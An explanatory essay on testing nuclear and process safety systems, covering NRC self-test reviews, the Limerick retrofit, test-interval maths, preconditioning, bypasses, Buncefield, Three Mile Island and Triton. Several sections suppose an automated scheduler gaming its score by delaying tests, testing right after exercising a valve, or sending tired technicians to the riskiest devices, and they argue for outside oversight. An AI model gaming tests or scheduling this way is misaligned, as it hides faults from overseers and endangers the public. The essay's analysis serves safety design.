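Westinghouse then offered a condition under which plants would describe how their staff made sure that "faults are captured and investigated". The NRC staff rejected this as well. Investigating the faults that a self-test reports does not check whether the self-test works, since a broken self-test may report no faults. Westinghouse revised the text so that plant staff would also check the self-tests. But the draft evaluation five months later quoted the condition in wording close to the version that the NRC staff had rejected.

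Common Q has automatic functions that supervise its self-tests, and an alarm sounds in the control room if a self-test fails. The NRC staff accepted this automatic supervision only together with checks by people, because some failures of the supervising functions might otherwise be undetectable.

At Vogtle, operators and engineers carry out those checks. On their rounds, operators look for a "heartbeat" from each processor, a repeated signal that shows it is running. They also review the safety displays and note unexpected alarms. Each month, an engineer writes a report on the system's health using data from its internal event logs.

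These checks are useful but limited. A heartbeat, like a watchdog reset, shows that a processor is running but not that its self-tests would detect a fault. The monthly report depends on logs that the protection system wrote. Plant staff don't routinely introduce faults to see whether the self-tests find them, so the evidence that the self-tests work comes mainly from their development, when Westinghouse tested them and the NRC reviewed the company's methods. Outside engineers can't easily check that evidence, because the public version of the draft omits many details as trade secrets.

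The table of objections also shows that operators depend on one kind of component, the interface and test processor, to learn of most of the faults on Westinghouse's lists. The same processor also compares the channels. Some Common Q systems don't have this processor. The NRC staff refused to let plants with those systems drop their channel checks, and Westinghouse agreed that those plants would need to explain how their operators would learn of faults.

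Redundancy partly reassured the staff. The typical system has four divisions, each running its own self-tests, so if a faulty self-test disables one, the other three can still protect the reactor. This reasoning holds for random failures but is weaker for software bugs, because all four divisions may run the same test software.

Westinghouse also complained about the draft, in which the staff had made approval depend on an "acceptable risk profile" for each plant. The company asked for more guidance on how a plant could tell whether it had one. The NRC's *Submittal of WCAP-18461-P-A/WCAP-l8461-NP-A, Revision 1* (2020) records the release of the accepted version of the topical report on 1 December.

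### Limerick

The largest use of Common Q at an older plant is at Limerick, which has two reactors from 1986 and 1990. Its owner, Constellation, is replacing several analogue protection systems with a single digital one, as part of a project that Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved* puts at $167 million. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* describes it as the first large-scale upgrade to a digital safety system at an operating US nuclear plant. The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation LLC; Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2; Exemption* (2024) says Constellation planned the work around refuelling shutdowns in 2026 for Unit 1 and 2027 for Unit 2.

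Approval was slow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (March 2024) said that industry and the NRC had largely dealt with the regulatory barriers to such upgrades. Constellation had applied 18 months earlier, but the NRC did not amend the licences until 2 January 2026, after Constellation had sent 30 supplementary letters.

The amendments remove several surveillance requirements, partly because of the self-tests, but many tests of physical equipment remain. Staff must still simulate an emergency start of the core cooling systems and verify that each automatic valve moves to the correct position. They must also show that the high-pressure cooling pump delivers at least 5,600 gallons a minute, which no self-test in the electronics could show.

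The NRC paid close attention to how the operators would learn of a fault. The modules that send commands to valves and pumps report faults through both the new protection system and a separate plant control system called Ovation. If a module fails when it is needed, both systems alert the operators that the equipment did not take the command. At Three Mile Island, the control room had shown only that the command had gone out. Constellation demonstrated the alarms to NRC staff on a simulator. Operators will always be able to see a summary of each division's health on one screen. Washington Metro's computer, by contrast, deleted fault alarms after a minute.

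Ovation also guards against a bug that all four divisions share. If the whole Common Q part of the system failed, Ovation would take some protective actions automatically and the operators would take others by hand. The NRC required this backup in addition to the self-tests.

Even with the self-tests, Constellation still had to show that the hardware could withstand its surroundings. The company's tests for electromagnetic interference had found 68 anomalies, and the production hardware differed from the test specimens in 51 ways that needed further study. Under a new licence condition, Constellation must finish this testing and analysis before Unit 1 restarts with the new system. Interference can make a self-test give a false result, much as stray pulses did with the track circuit near Fort Totten.

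### Self-tests in logic chips

Westinghouse has since asked for similar treatment for a newer product, the Advanced Logic System v2. It uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. An ordinary processor works through a program step by step, so other work can delay a self-test or keep it from running. Westinghouse argued that its chips avoid this problem and are certain to complete their self-tests.

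In February 2026, NRC staff accepted Westinghouse's method for replacing tests by people with self-tests, but did not yet accept the system itself. *Safety Evaluation of Topical Report WCAP-18810-P/NP* notes that nobody had formally developed or tested a physical version of the system, so tests will need to demonstrate the certainty that Westinghouse claimed. The staff also called Westinghouse's proposed changes to the standard technical specifications premature, and wanted a specific design and operating experience first.

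The regulator's staff were stricter about language than in 2020. Westinghouse had written of "eliminating" surveillance requirements, but the staff explained that plants would still have a legal duty to test and would meet it partly with self-tests in place of some manual tests. A plant must therefore keep formal records of how its employees established that the self-tests were working over a given period.

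Westinghouse and the NRC also disagreed about where the channel operational test begins. Westinghouse's diagram showed the test starting inside the input board, but under the NRC's definition, a technician should inject the signal as close to the sensor as practicable. A self-test that starts at the board can miss a fault in the wiring outside it, so the plant could lose a check that the manual test provided.

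Another proposed self-test confirms that the stored trip limits have not changed and that each new limit is stored as the technician entered it. Westinghouse argued that this could replace manual tests of whether the system trips at the right point. The self-test would catch corrupted data but not a limit the technician entered wrongly.

The alarms matter even more in this design because the main logic board, if it loses contact with an input board, carries on with the last good data it received. That avoids a needless shutdown, but the board may then be using an old reading, so the operators need to know. Only two boards relay reports of such faults from the rest of the system. The staff therefore required tests to show that if either or both of those boards fail, the system goes to a safe or known state and the operators find out.

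### Longer intervals instead of no tests

Plants can also keep a manual test but do it less often. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Idaho National Laboratory is leading research with several partners on how to do this for digital equipment that tests itself. They are working out how plants could use an NRC-approved approach in which a plant changes its own test intervals after assessing the risk.

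The earlier formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) shows how much self-tests might allow. If C is the diagnostic coverage, the PFD stays the same when

new interval = old interval / (1 − C)

A device that would need a yearly test without self-tests could go 10 years between tests by people if its self-tests detect 90% of failures, or two and a half years if they detect 60%. If the estimated detection rate is 90% but the true rate is 60%, the device's probability of failing on demand would be four times the calculated value.

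The formula also assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate, as they roughly do in hardware. Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present from installation and causes a failure only under the right conditions, so the time since the last test is little help in predicting one. The NRC warns that methods for setting hardware test intervals do not apply directly to software.

Lengthening the interval between manual tests has an advantage over dropping them, because even a manual test every few years can reveal that a plant has overestimated what its self-tests cover.

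## Who should decide when a safety device is tested?

A protection system can calculate sensible test dates and bring a test forward when a device may be faulty. Someone else should set the longest interval allowed between tests and choose the exact time of any test that counts as evidence. An untested device has no recorded faults until it fails, so the system could keep its record clean by delaying tests. If it also chose the exact time, it could test a valve minutes after the valve last moved, when it may move more easily than after months of standing still.

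### The best interval

The formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) treats tests as free, so it always favours more of them. In practice a device is often out of service while a technician tests it. Suppose a device has no self-tests, suffers dangerous failures at a rate λ, and goes out of service for d hours every T hours for a test. Hidden failures make it unavailable for a share λT/2 of the time, and tests for a share d/T:

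U(T) = λT/2 + d/T

More frequent tests shrink the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

dU/dT = λ/2 − d/T² = 0, so T = √(2d/λ)

At the best test interval, the device loses as much time to tests as to hidden failures. With 2 dangerous failures per million hours and 4 hours of downtime per test, the best interval is √(2 × 4 / 0.000002) = 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks.

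| Interval between tests | Share of time lost to hidden failures | Share of time lost to tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 1 month | 0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1 year | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| 5 years | 0.044 | 0.0001 | 0.044 |

Weekly tests leave this device less available than yearly ones. In *Nuclear Plant Reliability Analysis*, Karimi, Rasmussen and colleagues (1978) credit the square-root formula to an earlier author, Jacobs, and warn that testing more often than the optimum is not cautious. Assuming a higher failure rate than expected is not cautious either, because it also leads to too many tests.

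The total changes slowly near the optimum, so doubling or halving the interval raises it by only a quarter, to 0.005. The best interval depends on the square root of the failure rate, so an engineer can misjudge that rate by a factor of four and still raise the total by no more than a quarter. A plant therefore loses little if a person sets a round figure, such as every three months, instead of letting a machine fine-tune the date.

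Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture at MIT, calculates the downtime per test as the test time plus the repair time multiplied by the share of tests that lead to a repair. In his example, a device fails once in 10,000 hours, each test takes 25 hours, and 1% of tests lead to a 60-hour repair. The best interval between tests is then about 716 hours, or a month. Faults that the test cannot find add a nearly constant amount to the total unavailability, so they barely affect the best interval.

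Self-tests lengthen the best test interval. If they detect 90% of dangerous failures, a tenth as many stay hidden, but the best interval grows by only a factor of √10, from 2,000 hours to about 6,300. Lengthening it tenfold would keep the PFD where it was without self-tests, losing most of the improvement they could bring. A test that leaves the device in service, such as a brief partial stroke, has no downtime to balance against hidden failures, so wear, which the formula omits, limits how often to run it.

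The formula also describes one device on its own. Karimi and colleagues note that when either of two redundant devices can do the job, it works for each separately. It doesn't apply when two of three devices must agree. For complex systems, the researchers recommend searching for the best intervals by computer.

For redundant devices, the timing of the tests relative to each other also matters. Suppose two devices fail independently, each with failure rate λ, and each is tested every T hours. If technicians test both on the same day, the chance that both have failed t hours later is (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval. If the tests alternate, half an interval apart, the average is 5λ²T²/24, or about 38% lower, because the two devices are never both near the end of their test intervals. Alternating the tests also helps reveal common-cause failures sooner. If a shared fault disables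 both devices, the next test of either one can reveal it, and that test is never more than half an interval away.

### A score based on recorded downtime

The best test interval balances time lost to testing against time lost to undetected failures, but the log records only the testing time while a failure stays hidden. Suppose a scheduler's score depends on recorded downtime. Moving the test from every 2,000 hours to once a year improves the score fourfold, because recorded downtime falls from 0.002 to about 0.0005. But true unavailability rises from 0.004 to about 0.009, so the device is more than twice as likely to be out of action when it is needed.

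A better score would include an estimate of the hidden time. When a test finds that the device has failed, the scorer could add half the time since the last successful test, because on average the failure happened midway. Each test has about a λT chance of finding a failure, and each failure adds T/2 hours, so the added time averages λT/2 per hour over many intervals. This is the term missing from the log, and including it would give the scheduler its best score when it tests at the truly optimal interval.

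This correction has two weaknesses. The penalty applies only after a test, so a scheduler with a yearly score could put the test off until the following year. Someone else has to set a deadline to prevent this. The penalty also depends on the test finding the failure, and a scheduler that moves the device before testing it may remove the evidence.

### Preconditioning

Nuclear regulators use the term "preconditioning" for changing a device's physical condition before or during a test, which can hide a fault. In *Maintenance* (1998), a guide for its inspectors, the NRC says it expects plants to test equipment in its as-found condition, before anyone has adjusted, cleaned or exercised it. Preconditioning is unacceptable if it changes how the device performs and so produces a passing result.

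The guide draws its examples from inspection reports. At one plant, technicians lubricated the stems of four valves before timing their movement. The valves supplied a spray system inside the containment, the building that holds in radioactive material after an accident. The lubricant could have freed a stem that would have stuck in an emergency. At another plant, the written procedure required technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate several circuit breakers before the "as-found" test.

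The hardest example to spot involved pairs of valves on heat exchangers. One control room switch opened both valves in a pair, "A" and "B", and the plant timed them every three months. An operator turned the switch and timed "A" while "B" opened too, then closed both, turned the switch again and timed "B". This meant "B" had always moved shortly before its own test. If three months of standing still had made it sluggish, the first, untimed movement might have freed it. The NRC issued a violation even though nobody had touched the valve with a tool or a grease gun.

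The order of tests can cause the same problem by accident. The NRC describes a plant that scheduled a test of the valves that feed compressed air to start an emergency diesel engine. The test came just after technicians had prepared the engine for a different test, which included turning it over with compressed air through the same valves. Each task may look sensible on its own. The NRC warns that the order can change between cycles, so a test that was sound in one cycle may not be sound in the next.

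Under pressure to save time, some plants routinely scheduled a required periodic test after maintenance, so that one test could serve both purposes. Such a test can show that the maintenance left the device working, but not whether the device would have worked during the months before, which is what a search for hidden failures needs to establish.

Some preconditioning is acceptable if it protects people or equipment and someone has evaluated it in advance. One make of diesel engine tended to collect water in its cylinders when idle, and starting it then could wreck it. Plants may therefore clear the water before some tests, but they should check how much comes out and must still make some starts without clearing it. The NRC also accepts venting gas from a pump weekly if the pump is tested at random times during the week.

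Inspectors have five questions to consider:

- Does the practice ensure that the device will pass?
- Would the device have failed without it?
- Does it bypass or mask the as-found condition?
- Does the plant routinely do preventive maintenance just before the test?
- Does it do that maintenance only for convenience in scheduling?

If the answer to any of the questions is yes, and the practice meets the definition of unacceptable preconditioning, the inspector should evaluate whether the plant has violated NRC regulations.

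The 1998 guide is still in use. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 July 2026, repeats the guide's definition of unacceptable preconditioning and refers inspectors to the guide when they have concerns. The procedure calls for inspectors to sample at least 30 to 35 routine and post-maintenance tests a year at most sites, and to prioritize watching tests in the field over reading the paperwork.

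A protection system that both exercises and tests a valve could repeat the "B" valve's pattern without anyone noticing. Suppose the logic unit on the pressure vessel moves the valve every Sunday at 1:00 to stop it sticking, and runs the official timed closure at 1:10 on the first Sunday of each quarter. The valve must close within 4 seconds. It takes 2 seconds if it has moved recently, but 6 after standing still for a week. Because each official test comes ten minutes after an exercise, the valve passes every time, even though it would be too slow for almost every real demand.

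A scheduler that adjusts its own timetable could learn this arrangement by trial and error. If it has some freedom over the hour of the test and a passing result improves its score, it will score better by testing soon after the valve is exercised. Under the corrected score in the previous example, it also avoids a penalty for each hidden failure that exercise clears before the test. The preconditioning would not be written anywhere in the software, so an inspector would have to look for it in the times when the valve moved.

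The simplest remedy is for the logic unit to time the valve's first movement, the 1:00 stroke, and count it as the test. Alternatively, someone else could pick a random time between exercises for the official test, as in the NRC's pump example. Demands can come at any time in the week, so this would fairly sample the valve's condition when a demand comes. Stopping the exercise to make the test look stricter would be a mistake, since regular movement may be what keeps the valve working.

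### Who sets the intervals at US nuclear plants

At most US nuclear plants, the owner now sets the interval for most periodic tests. The technical specifications in a plant's licence used to fix both the test and its interval. Under a surveillance frequency control programme, the test stays in the licence, but the interval moves to a list that the owner can change without a licence amendment. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote the method for changing the intervals, and the NRC approved it.

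The owner's staff propose changes to test intervals. NEI's *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007) lists possible reasons, including safety, radiation dose, wear and mistakes during tests, but also the cost of the test, its effect on planned shutdowns and the risk to production. Poor test results can be a reason to shorten an interval. To lengthen one, staff usually move to the next standard step, such as from monthly to quarterly.

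Engineers then review the device's history, the manufacturer's advice and industry codes. If the test itself helps keep the device in working order, for example by spreading lubricant over a bearing, they limit the interval to account for this. They use a computer model of the plant's accident risks to estimate how much the longer interval would raise the yearly frequency of reactor core damage. A single change must add less than one in a million per year, and all changes together must add less than one in 100,000. The limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

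To allow for uncertainty in the failure rate, engineers repeat the calculation with a rate three times higher. If the result is over the limit, the owner can still approve the change on other grounds, such as good experience with similar devices. For devices missing from the risk model, the owner can rely on a cruder estimate with limits ten times stricter, or argue without numbers that the effect is negligible. Such changes don't count towards the total, however many a plant makes.

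The final decision is made by what NEI calls an Independent Decisionmaking Panel, whose members work at the plant. A sample form lists the managers of engineering, maintenance and operations, a risk engineer, staff who coordinate maintenance and tests, and the engineer responsible for the system. On the same form, a risk engineer and a system manager or component specialist prepare the analysis that the panel reviews. The people who prepared the analysis may therefore also vote on it, and the managers on the panel benefit if a test becomes less frequent. The panel brings several kinds of expertise to the decision, but its review isn't independent verification, which is a check by a party that did not do the work and does not rely on the account of those who did.

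After a test interval changes, the owner must monitor the device. If it starts failing tests and the longer interval is part of the cause, the panel must restore the earlier interval. Before extending an interval a second time, the owner needs three successful tests in a row if the current interval is six months or less, and two if it is longer.

Passing three tests in a row is weak evidence that a device is reliable. A device with 2 dangerous failures per million hours would pass three six-monthly tests about 97% of the time, and one that failed ten times as often would still pass all three about 77% of the time. NEI acknowledges that it can take several years to collect statistically meaningful data. The main protection against too long a test interval is therefore the risk calculation, which depends on failure rates from earlier tests. If preconditioning hid failures in those tests, the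 calculation will support an interval that is too long.

Outside review comes mostly after the fact. Under the 2026 inspection procedure, NRC inspectors can check whether an owner followed the steps, stayed within the risk limits and got the panel's approval, but they don't have to examine the risk analysis in depth.

The NRC briefly took a stricter view when it cited the Byron plant in Illinois for changing test intervals without a separate formal review under federal rules, but it withdrew the violation in 2018. According to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, Byron had made 14 such changes, and the stricter reading would have affected more than 270 across the industry. More than 80% of operating plants had adopted the programme by then. The NRC still approves the method and inspects its use, so NEI overstated the result when it described it as freedom from NRC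 oversight.

An automated protection system could collect failure data, run the risk calculation and propose a test interval, while people outside the system approve any extension. This arrangement suits a protection system better than full control of the test schedule would. But if those people rely on failure rates from the system's own tests, they also need some tests that it did not schedule.

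### How the time of day changes an inspection

An honest inspector can also find fewer faults at some times than at others. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied thousands of visits by local health departments to restaurants and other food businesses. They examined how the number of violations recorded varied with the visit's place in the day and with what the inspector had found at the previous business.

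Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day. If that effect compounds, the fifth visit of the day yields about 12% fewer than the first. Visits that risked running past the end of the usual working day yielded 5.07% fewer violations. Ibanez and Toffel attribute the decline to tiredness and, for the late visits, to reluctance to work longer. A further analysis indicated that scheduling cleaner places later in the day did not explain the decline.

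Each violation at one business raised the number inspectors recorded at the next business by 1.51%. Inspectors also became stricter after visiting a business whose record had worsened, but not more lenient after visiting one whose record had improved. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also reports that inspectors recorded more violations after visiting businesses with worse compliance.

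These were ordinary working visits, not a randomised experiment, but the sample was large. Ibanez and Toffel count 5,328 first visits of the day and 3,618 second visits in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. The effects may be smaller for valves, because a technician compares a closing time with a written limit, while a health inspector has to judge whether a kitchen is dirty enough to record. But a valve inspection also involves judgement, such as deciding whether rust on a stem is worth reporting, and a tired technician may skip a step.

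Technicians' tiredness is another reason to be careful about letting a logic unit schedule the tests they carry out. If a scheduler scores better when technicians report fewer faults, it could raise its score by assigning the devices most likely to be faulty at the end of a long shift, when tired technicians are more likely to miss faults. A person outside the system could prevent this by setting the order at random or by sending technicians to the riskiest devices first.

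### When surprise helps

Timing matters most when the inspected party can prepare. Suppose a company has to keep a valve lubricated, which costs $1,000 a week, and the valve sticks in any week the company skips. An inspector can afford one visit every four weeks on average and fines the company $6,000 for a neglected valve. The company's cost in any one week depends on what both of them do:

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
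|---|---|---|
| Company lubricates the valve | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Company neglects the valve | $6,000 | $0 |

If the inspector always comes in the fourth week, the company lubricates the valve only that week. It spends $1,000 every four weeks, the inspector finds a perfect valve each time, and the vessel is unprotected for three weeks out of four.

Now suppose the inspector decides each week at random, with a one in four chance of a visit. Neglect costs the company an average of $6,000 / 4 = $1,500 a week, so it is cheaper to lubricate the valve every week. The inspector makes no more visits than before, but the valve now works all the time. In general, surprise deters neglect when

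chance of a visit × fine > cost of upkeep

If the fine were only $3,000, the company would rather risk paying it. The random visits would still reveal the neglect, unlike the visits in the fourth week.

The inspector has to make a new random draw each week to decide whether to visit. Picking one random week in every block of four gives the same number of visits, but after a visit in the first week, the company knows it won't be inspected in the next three.

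A field experiment with fish vendors shows similar behaviour. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) varied how often inspectors enforced a ban on selling hake and how predictable their visits were. The study used mystery shoppers to measure illegal sales independently of what inspectors saw. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Frequent visits on a regular schedule gave vendors the most chances to learn it. A nightly test at a fixed hour is similarly easy for an adaptive maintainer, human or software, to learn.

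Corrosion can't prepare for a visit, so surprise does nothing to prevent random wear and can make its effects worse. With a test exactly every four weeks, a failure stays hidden for two weeks on average. With a one in four chance each week, the average gap between tests is still four weeks, but some gaps are much longer, and a random failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If G is the gap between tests, the average hidden time is

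(average of G²) / (2 × average of G) = 28 / 8 = 3.5 weeks

Random failures would make the valve unavailable 75% more of the time, with the same number of tests. A plant that faces both problems can keep regular tests to catch wear and add a few on random dates to catch preparation for a test.

The maintainer must not have access to the random test dates in advance, so the logic unit should not draw them. Unannounced tests also achieve little if a system can detect that a test has begun and behave differently. Even when an outsider chooses the date, a technician usually has to bypass the device before testing it, and if the logic unit controls the bypass, the technician's request gives it advance notice.

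## Who may switch a safety device off, and who confirms it is back on?

A protection system may request a bypass, but someone else should normally grant it, and a signal that the maintainer does not produce should confirm that the device is back in service. The worst problems tend to come at the end of the job, when a technician has disabled a device to test it, the device has passed, and nobody properly restores it. Such mistakes are also a good reason to automate part of the work.

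### A bypass on the pressure vessel

To test one of the vessel's three pressure sensors, a technician closes a small isolation valve in the pipe between the vessel and the sensor, applies a known pressure with a hand pump and compares it with the reading. During the test, the logic unit has to ignore the sensor, or the test pressure would count as a vote for a shutdown.

| Step | On the vessel | What can go wrong if one party does everything |
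|---|---|---|
| Request | The technician names the sensor, the reason and the time needed | Nobody questions the reason |
| Permission | A supervisor checks that the other two sensors are working | A second sensor goes out of service while the first is still off |
| Disabling | The technician turns a key to bypass the sensor, then closes the isolation valve | The technician disables the wrong sensor and doesn't notice |
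| Test | The technician applies the known pressure and notes the reading | After a failed test, the technician repeats it until it passes and records only the pass |
| Restoration | The technician opens the isolation valve and turns the key back | The key goes back but the isolation valve stays closed |
| Confirmation | An operator checks that the sensor follows the vessel's pressure | The person who forgot the valve reports that it is open |

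Permission matters because a bypass changes how the other sensors vote. Normally any two of the three can order a shutdown. If the logic unit treats the bypassed sensor as reading normal, both of the others have to work. If it counts the bypassed sensor as a vote for a shutdown, either of the others is enough. When each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed unnoticed, independently of the rest, the chance that the sensors would miss a surge is:

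- 0.03% with all three in service
- 2% with one bypassed and treated as normal
- 0.01% with one bypassed and counted as a vote for a shutdown

Counting the bypassed sensor as a vote to shut down is even safer than having no bypass, but then a single false high reading stops the gas. Operators who want to avoid needless shutdowns will be tempted to treat the sensor as normal, which makes a miss more than 60 times as likely. If a second sensor were bypassed the same way, the sensors could not trigger a shutdown at all.

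Restoration has a different problem, which is that it comes after the test. A pass shows that the sensor worked while the technician was pumping, but not that anyone opened the isolation valve afterwards. If r is the chance that a technician leaves a device disabled, and the mistake lasts until the next test, then for a device without self-tests

PFD ≈ λT/2 + r

With the earlier failure rate of 2 per million hours and a yearly test, the first term is about 0.009. If technicians leave the device disabled once in 100 tests, the PFD is about 0.019. Monthly tests would cut the first term to 0.0007, but the second would stay at 0.01 because each test is another chance to make the mistake. Finding the mistake quickly helps much more. If a signal reveals it within a day, the second term in the yearly case falls to 0.01/365, or about 0.00003.

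### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

Besides the relief valve that stuck open, two other valves were in the wrong position at Three Mile Island. When the pumps feeding the plant's steam generators stopped on 28 March 1979, three emergency pumps started automatically, but none of their water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. These valves were supposed to be open except during one test of the pumps, and staff had closed them for that test two days earlier.

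The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident someone noticed the closed valves, and an operator opened them from the control room.

Investigators never established why the valves were closed. Staff may have failed to reopen them after the test. Operators may instead have closed them again by mistake in the first moments of the accident, or someone may have closed them from elsewhere in the plant. If the valves had stayed closed since the test, several crews had worked their shifts without noticing. The plant had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes.

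Two lights in the control room correctly showed that these valves were closed, whereas the signal from the relief valve was misleading. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The missing water had no significant effect on the outcome of the accident, but it distracted the operators from the relief valve, which was the main problem.

### The test lever at Buncefield

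On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had a gauge for the operators and a separate switch near the top that should have sounded an alarm and closed the incoming pipelines. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, starting a fire that burned for five days. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

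The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report from Britain's regulators of major hazard sites, explains how routine testing had disabled the tank's high-level switch. The tank's lid floated on the petrol. If it rose too far, it would lift a weight, which would move a magnet and trigger the switch. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever that moved the same magnet. The lever could also be lowered, because some customers used the same model to detect low levels. Lowering it served no purpose on a high-level switch and stopped the switch from working.

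A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After periodic tests, the lever was either down or free to fall. The tests showed that the magnet, the switch and the alarm circuit worked, but they couldn't show whether the lever would stay in place afterwards.

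A second signature might not have helped, because none of the depot's staff knew that the lever needed a padlock. A colleague sent to confirm that the switch was back in service could have seen the unsecured lever and approved it. TAV Engineering, which made the switch, had not explained what the padlock was for. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that prevents the lever from dropping below the middle position.

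The depot had also kept tanks in use for long periods without a working switch. By the first week of April 2004, people there knew that the tank's previous switch didn't work, but the tank stayed in use and the new switch didn't arrive until 1 July. A busy tank nearby operated without such a switch for at least nine months. Keeping a tank in use with a broken safety device is in effect bypassing the device without a permit or an end date.

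### Why plants separate control from protection

A control system keeps a process in its normal range. On the vessel, it might adjust the gas flow to hold the pressure near 80 bar, while the protection system closes the shut-off valve if the pressure reaches 90. If one computer did both jobs, a single fault could raise the pressure and block the shutdown.

Process plants therefore normally keep their control and protection systems separate under IEC 61511, their industry's standard for automated protection. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists the standard's reasons. Separation reduces common-cause failures, makes the protection system easier to validate, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound. It also helps keep intruders out of the protection system and leaves engineers free to change the control system,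 which they do far more often than they change the protection system. In a combined system, any of those changes could disturb a safety function.

General Design Criterion 24, a federal design requirement for US reactors, lets control and protection share a component only if adequate protection would remain after that component failed or someone took it out of service. Both conditions matter if, for example, the vessel's control system relies on sensor A and that sensor sticks at 70 bar. The control system lets in more gas to bring the reading up to 80, so the true pressure climbs. The fault has created the need for a shutdown and removed one of the three votes for it. Sensors B and C can still trigger it together, unless a technician has bypassed one of them and the logic unit treats the bypassed sensor as normal. The operators need to know about any such bypass, which is why the NRC's guidance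 on self-tests also covers bypass indications.

Many newer plants use integrated systems, in which control and protection have separate logic units but share a network and sometimes an engineer's workstation. A few run both in the same logic unit. Integration can have safety advantages. The 61508 Association points out that when one supplier provides both systems, the designers have to address shared faults explicitly, typically by using different hardware and software, and an outside body certifies the result. Plants that use two suppliers tend to assume that the products won't share a fault. Putting both functions in one logic unit can also increase diagnostic coverage.

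The conditions are mostly about people and access. The Association recommends separate documents and test procedures for the protection system and, preferably, separate engineering teams. A shared workstation needs access controls so that someone working on the control system can't change the protection by accident. The Association warns that using a single logic unit for both systems may require significant extra measures and makes independence harder to demonstrate. *Demonstrating Separation and Independence of Automated Systems* (2015), a conference paper, says that only automation specialists may be able to show or understand that the parts of an integrated system are independent enough. A supervisor who has to approve a bypass may not have that expertise.

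Separate hardware does not make safety systems independent if the same people maintain them. Buncefield's gauge and switch were different devices, but Motherwell maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch. HSE treats shared maintenance procedures and personnel as a link between systems, much like a shared power supply, and expects plants to define how they keep the systems independent despite that link. An automated maintainer that could bypass devices in both systems would link them in the same way.

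### Triton and standing write access

In 2017 intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that was built to alter those controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that should have blocked program changes when set to "run", but someone had left it in "program". The attack was discovered after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant.

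Engineers occasionally need write access to a safety controller to install or correct its program. At this plant, the access stayed open between those occasions, so the intruders could use it without authorization. A key switch is a strong barrier to a remote attacker, who can't walk up to the cabinet and turn it, but only while it is in the position that blocks write access.

Buncefield had a milder form of the same weakness. Everyone in the control room could change any setting in the tank gauging system, including the alarm levels. The COMAH Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the explosion.

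A protection system that maintains itself could do so without constant write access. It could run most self-tests with permission only to read values and inject marked test signals. Changes to trip limits or to the program are rare enough for a person to unlock each one. Program changes deserve more care than bypasses, which are visible, because an altered program can disable a device while every indicator looks normal.

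### How often maintenance leaves equipment faulty

The best case for automating some of this work comes from records of human error. In *Human Errors Related to Maintenance and Modifications*, Laakso, Pyy and Reiman (1998) reviewed about 4,400 fault and repair records from the two Olkiluoto reactors in Finland, dating from 1992 to 1994. They discussed the doubtful cases with the plant's maintenance foremen. They counted only errors found after the maintenance team had returned its work permit, so the totals exclude mistakes the team caught during the job.

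Laakso and colleagues found 334 cases that pointed to human error, of which 206 were single errors. Nearly all the others were multiple reports of the same events. After combining these reports, they identified 14 events in which people made the same mistake on redundant equipment, or a mistake with the same effect. Eight of the 14 were serious enough to stop equipment from doing its job, and six of those eight were in safety systems.

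Some of the errors were failures to restore equipment to its normal state. In one of the 14 events, staff left the trip limits for neutron flux, a measure of reactor power, too low after testing a valve. A limit that is too low would normally cause a needless shutdown, but a limit that is too high could delay a necessary one. Omissions made up 49 of the 206 single errors. For the small valves in the pipes that lead to instruments, such as the isolation valve on the vessel, they made up 8 of 12.

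Of the 127 single errors that dated from refuelling shutdowns, 39% were still undetected when the reactor returned to power. Periodic tests and other preventive work revealed only about a fifth of all single errors. Most of the others were revealed by alarms or control room displays, or noticed by people walking past.

*Systematic Analysis and Prevention of Human Originated Common Cause Failures* (Laakso, 2006) adds figures for 1995 to 1997 from the two reactors at Loviisa, Finland's other nuclear plant. Researchers identified 149 single errors and 34 shared ones among 14,091 work orders. These totals are not comparable with Olkiluoto's because the researchers examined only a selection of the Loviisa work orders, but the same kinds of mistake appear. At one Loviisa reactor, flow meters on the boron feed pumps did not work during power operation because nobody had opened the valves in their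 connecting pipes after a modification. Periodic tests, maintenance and condition monitoring found only 4 of the 34 shared errors, while 9 emerged when someone tried to use the equipment.

This evidence can't be used to estimate r, the chance of leaving a device disabled after a test, because the researchers counted errors but not the jobs that went well. The 1 in 100 used earlier is therefore only an assumption. *An analysis of maintenance failures at a nuclear power plant*, a paper based on the same Olkiluoto records, describes the safety significance of the errors as generally small. Laakso and colleagues concluded that doing no maintenance would reduce safety much more than the errors did.

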